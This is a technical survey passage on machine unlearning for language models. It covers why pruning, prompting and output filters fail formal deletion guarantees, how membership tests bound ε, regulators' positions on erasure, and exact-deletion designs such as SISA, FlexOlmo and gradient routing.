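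A proof about exact numbers also has to hold for the rounded numbers in the file a company releases. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the file itself. For linear models, they calculate an upper limit on the file's distance from the exact retrained solution, without computing that solution. A file can solve the company's stored equations perfectly and still be too far from the retrained solution, because those equations have accumulated rounding errors from earlier deletions. In their language-model test, they freeze a network with 3 billion weights and delete data only from a linear layer on top, as in the RoBERTa experiment. As the example of the 0.001 weight shows, a limit on distance doesn't by itself make two models indistinguishable, so it would still need to be combined with noise.

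Some common methods may be unable to match retraining at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as plain gradient ascent. They take two linear models that trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, and show that gradient ascent drives their predictions apart. The squared difference eventually grows at least as fast as

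$$(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the data and the step size. If ρ is 0.1, this factor is almost 14,000 after 50 steps. Two models that are so far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model.

Their experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion weights also showed that the order of training strongly affects unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the unwanted answers by 14.9 when Llama-8B had trained on the forget set in the first of four stages, but by only 2.9 when the forget set came last.

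The theorem compares both models with a single retrained model, but a company that retrained would presumably keep its own training order. Each model would then have a different retrained model as its target, and the theorem doesn't rule out that both could reach their targets. It also doesn't cover selective pruning, which uses activations and a retain set, or prompting, which changes no weights.

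### Why pruning fails the definition

None of the papers on pruning makes the following argument, but it follows directly from the definition. Selective pruning sets all the input and output weights of the chosen neurons to exactly zero. Let T be the property "at least one feed-forward neuron has only zero weights". Every pruned model has this property, so P(U ∈ T) is 1. If p is the probability that a retrained model has it, the first inequality becomes

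$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge 1 - e^{\varepsilon} p$$

Ordinary training starts from random weights and almost never leaves one at exactly zero. In a layer that works with lists of 4,096 numbers, a neuron has 4,096 input weights, 4,096 output weights and usually a bias. Rounding might turn a few of these into zeros, but hardly ever all of them, so p is practically zero. That makes δ practically 1 for any reasonable ε, so there is no guarantee.

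The same argument applies to DEPN and Forget-Retain Pruning, which also leave unusual patterns of zeros, but not to RELOAD, which resets weights to random values and then trains them again. Newatia and colleagues measure how closely RELOAD's results resemble a retrained model, but this measurement isn't a proof either.

One could object that the zeros are harmless because they reveal only that someone pruned the model. The argument depends on comparing a pruned model with an unpruned one, and the definition in Koloskova and colleagues allows other comparisons, such as with a retrained model that has also been pruned.

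But the comparison procedure can't use the forget set, and selective pruning needs the forget set to choose the neurons. Suppose there are m possible forget sets that leave the same retain set, and each leads to a different set of deleted neurons. A single comparison procedure would have to match all m kinds of pruned model. Adding up the m inequalities gives

$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{m}$$

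With 1,000 possible forget sets and ε = 1, δ is at least 0.997, which means the positions of the zeros can reveal what the developer removed.

A developer can avoid this problem by using text from outside the training data to choose which neurons to prune. To remove programming, for instance, they can use code that the model has never seen, and use the same code to prune the retrained model. Even then there is no proof, because the surviving neurons keep exactly the weights that training on the forget set gave them. A guarantee would require showing that these weights would probably have been much the same without the forget set, and nobody knows how to show this for a large language model.

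Koloskova and colleagues' guarantee for noisy training holds for any starting model, so a developer could prune a small network and then apply their training to get a provable guarantee. But the pruning would contribute nothing to that guarantee, and the noise would give the pruned weights new values.

### Why prompting fails the definition

Prompting leaves the weights as they were, so the unlearned model is simply A(D). This too is a direct consequence of the definition. The first inequality becomes

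$$P(A(D) \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D \setminus D_f) \in T) + \delta$$

The prompt no longer appears in the inequality, which holds only if training with the forget set already produced nearly the same distribution of models as training without it. In that case, there was nothing to unlearn. Guo and colleagues make the same point about differentially private training, where doing nothing counts as certified removal.

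Private training can guarantee this for one record, but the guarantee weakens quickly for larger requests. According to the standard formula that Koloskova and colleagues use, values of ε and δ for one record become

$$k\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad k\,e^{k\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

for k records. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.00001 for one record, they become 10 and about 2.2 for ten records, which is no guarantee at all. Private training also costs accuracy. In Koloskova and colleagues' test with 100 image classes, a privately trained model never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee.

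Counting the prompt as part of the model doesn't help, because ICUL puts the deleted records into the prompt, and a system that never had those records couldn't contain them. Checking whether the stored prompt contains Alice's record therefore tells the two systems apart, just as checking for the zeros left by pruning does. A filter that stores a list of names people have asked the operator to forget can be identified in the same way.

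A weaker guarantee could cover only the answers that a user sees. For every query q and every set S of possible answers, it would require

$$P(\text{answer}_U(q) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\text{answer}_R(q) \in S) + \delta$$

and the same inequality with U and R exchanged. A prompt or filter could meet this requirement in principle. Refusals are again a problem. If a filter refuses 95% of questions about someone and the retrained model refuses 0.1%, then with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(950), or about 6.9.

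The guarantee would also have to hold for a series of queries. If the answers are independent and each query has an ε of 0.1, the total for 100 queries can reach 10. Someone would also have to prove the inequality for every possible query, including ones the filter doesn't recognise. Nobody has done this for the guardrails described earlier.

### Lower bounds from tests

If there is no proof, tests can at least show how large ε must be. In LiRA-Forget, the membership test by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a tester has to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Since "the tester calls this model unlearned" is one possible property T, the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) give

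$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

In the SQuAD experiment with five deletions, the tester recognised 1.83% of the models unlearned with ICUL at a false positive rate of 1%. With δ = 0, this gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.0183}{0.01} \approx 0.60$$

The corresponding figure is 0.88 for doing nothing and 0.34 for ICUL with ten deletions. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't report these values, but the values follow from the published rates. They are point estimates from small samples, so the true lower bounds may be somewhat different. They also depend on δ, and if δ is 0.0083, the result for five deletions is consistent with an ε of zero.

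The lower bound on ε fell from 0.88 to 0.60 with ICUL, but this does not show that ε itself fell. The bound can fall because the model has become more like a retrained one, or because the test has become worse at detecting the difference. A test that used paraphrases, thousands of queries or the model's weights might show that ε is much larger, and no number of unsuccessful tests can rule this out.

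Yang and Yeung (2026) give a practical example of the problem in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small language models invented facts, with 45 combinations of model and random seed, and developed a test for remaining knowledge using rephrased statements of those facts. The test rejected the models that had learned the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained models in 44. But when they lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount, which resembles an output filter, the altered models passed every output-based test in 12 of the 45 cases.

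Retrained models also vary too much for a comparison with just one of them to establish whether unlearning worked. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the log probability of a fact shifted by at least 0.93 in a tenth of cases, which changes its probability by a factor of at least 2.5. Even allowing for this variation, only 28% of the unlearned models that passed Yang and Yeung's test for remaining knowledge were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

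Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that final weights alone can't prove unlearning, because training with and without a record can lead to the same weights. Each training step usually follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples. If the deleted record has a gradient of 3 and the other example in its batch has a gradient of 1, the average is 2. A batch of two other examples, each with a gradient of 2, would produce the same step. A company could therefore write a false training log that leaves out the record but leads to nearly identical weights.

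For this reason, Thudi and colleagues define unlearning as a property of the procedure that produced the model, and want auditors to check the procedure. Zhao and colleagues mention cryptographic proofs that a company carried out a particular computation. Such a proof could confirm that the company retrained the model without someone's data, or that it pruned the model as promised, but not that the pruning removed the data's influence.

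*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a way to give users some evidence that a company has acted on their request. For each text, the company subtracts the unlearned model's log probability from the original model's and divides by the number of tokens. If the result is large for the user's data and small for other people's, the unlearning has evidently affected the right data. If the result for the user's data is too small, the company trains the model further to raise it to a target of 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average.

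This is weak evidence of deletion. A retrained model might give many of the same tokens a fairly high probability, so a model can differ greatly from the original without closely resembling a retrained one. The company also trains the model to produce the difference that it then presents as evidence. In the system that Tiwary and colleagues propose, the original model holds as much of the user's data as before and still drafts every answer, and the program uses the same difference to reject drafts that reveal too much.

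### Does the data have to leave the weights?

Thaker and colleagues hold that only the outputs matter when users have API access. They accept that a guardrail doesn't meet definitions of unlearning based on the weights, but say that fine-tuning hasn't proved harder to circumvent than guardrails. In their view, neither approach has conclusively been shown to satisfy the law. They think a future law might require fine-tuning, but that researchers would first need much stricter definitions and tests.

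The opposing view is that unlearning has to remove the data's influence from the model itself. Koloskova and colleagues write that deleting records from storage isn't enough if the information remains in a trained model. Newatia and colleagues distinguish the risk that someone might steal stored data from the risk that someone might reconstruct it from a model. The first risk accumulates for as long as the company keeps the data, and the second for as long as it keeps the model. A prompt leaves the second risk in place indefinitely, and ICUL also prolongs the first.

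These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about what could happen to the weights. The case for guardrails assumes that the weights stay inside the company. But companies suffer break-ins, employees have access to the weights, and a company may later publish an old model. A person who asks for deletion can't control any of this.

European data-protection authorities have taken different positions too. The Hamburg authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model doesn't store personal data as such, so erasure requests concern the inputs and outputs of the system around it. On this view, a reliable filter might be enough to satisfy such a request.

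The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter line in its Opinion 28/2024 that December, saying that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, by any means people are reasonably likely to use. If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, an authority can order the company to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model.

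France's authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2025 that companies consider retraining, but accepted that sufficiently robust filters may be enough where retraining would be disproportionate. None of the three authorities sets values for ε and δ. The Board's test is whether someone could extract the data, so a pruned model could pass it without being statistically close to a retrained one. An unchanged model behind a filter would be less likely to pass if outsiders could plausibly obtain the weights.

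### Where deletion is exact

Qiu and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material in ways nobody understands, so the result is hard to certify. Deletion can be exact if the data never mixed with the rest of the model.

The simplest case is an example that appeared only in a prompt. If an operator uses customer records as worked examples and has never trained the model on them, removing a record from the prompt removes all its influence on later answers. Deletion is harder when a program chooses the examples from a large collection, because the deleted record may have affected which others it chose. ERASE, the method in *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, groups similar records and picks examples from the groups. It rounds the groups' centres so that deleting one record seldom changes them and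 the program rarely has to repeat the selection.

Deleting a document from a retrieval store can also make a system forget it exactly. Many systems search a collection of documents for each query and put the best matches into the prompt. If an operator deletes a document and its search index entry, the system answers as if the document had never been there. This holds only if the operator also deletes any saved answers or summaries based on the document and never used it to train the model or the search program. Guo and colleagues give an older case of the same principle. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by looking up the most similar stored ones, can forget an example exactly by deleting it.

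Exact deletion is also possible for training data, with some preparation. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the data into parts called shards and trains a model on each. The models vote on the answer to a query. To delete a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a copy saved before that record was used in training. The other models were never trained on the record. If 100,000 records are split into ten equal shards, deleting one record means retraining one model on fewer than 10,000 records.

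The drawback is that each model learns from less data. This may be acceptable for a simple classifier, but ten language models each trained on a tenth of the text will probably write less well than one trained on all of it. An operator would also have to run all ten for every query.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 language model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models. Each data owner trains an expert on private data alongside a fixed public model, and the developers combine the experts into one network. An owner can withdraw by having their expert removed. Removing an expert is a kind of pruning, but the argument about zeros doesn't apply, because a network built without that owner would also lack the expert.

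The deletion is exact only if no other part of the network learned from the withdrawn data. That includes the router, if the developers trained it further after combining the experts. FlexOlmo makes it easy to remove all of one owner's data, but not to remove an individual record. If a patient asks a hospital to delete their record, the hospital has to retrain its expert without that record or withdraw the expert completely.

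Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the same goal but uses a single network. During training, chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes afterwards. The removal isn't exact, because the rest of the network trains while that part is active and adapts to it, and because any unwanted text the developer failed to label can affect every weight.

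Gradient routing doesn't need a complete list of the unwanted text. Cloud and colleagues found that related material without a label also tends to end up in the part of the model chosen for the unwanted text, presumably because that part already handles such material. SISA, by contrast, can delete only records that someone has identified. A developer who wants to remove a skill may therefore get more from gradient routing, even though it is supported by experiments rather than a proof.

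### Why exact deletion may leave the fact

All these guarantees concern data, and the same fact may appear in other data, as the woman's address does in the planning minutes. If a company used SISA, it could delete her forum post exactly, but a model trained on another shard might have learned her address from the minutes. If it deleted her post from a retrieval store, the language model might still be able to produce the address from its training. The guarantee would hold in both cases, because a system that had never had her post would also be able to produce the address.

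A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt, which is useful when the material is harmless. Peng and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for using a forgotten fact when the prompt contains it. On Gemma-2B-IT, this raised the average score for such answers from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, while the model's recall of the facts without help changed by about two percentage points.

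When the goal is to remove a dangerous skill, a model's ability to use information in its prompt is a weakness. A model retrained without a set of hazardous documents could still read one if a user pasted it into the prompt, and might help the user follow it. Exact unlearning would require the unlearned model to be just as capable of this.
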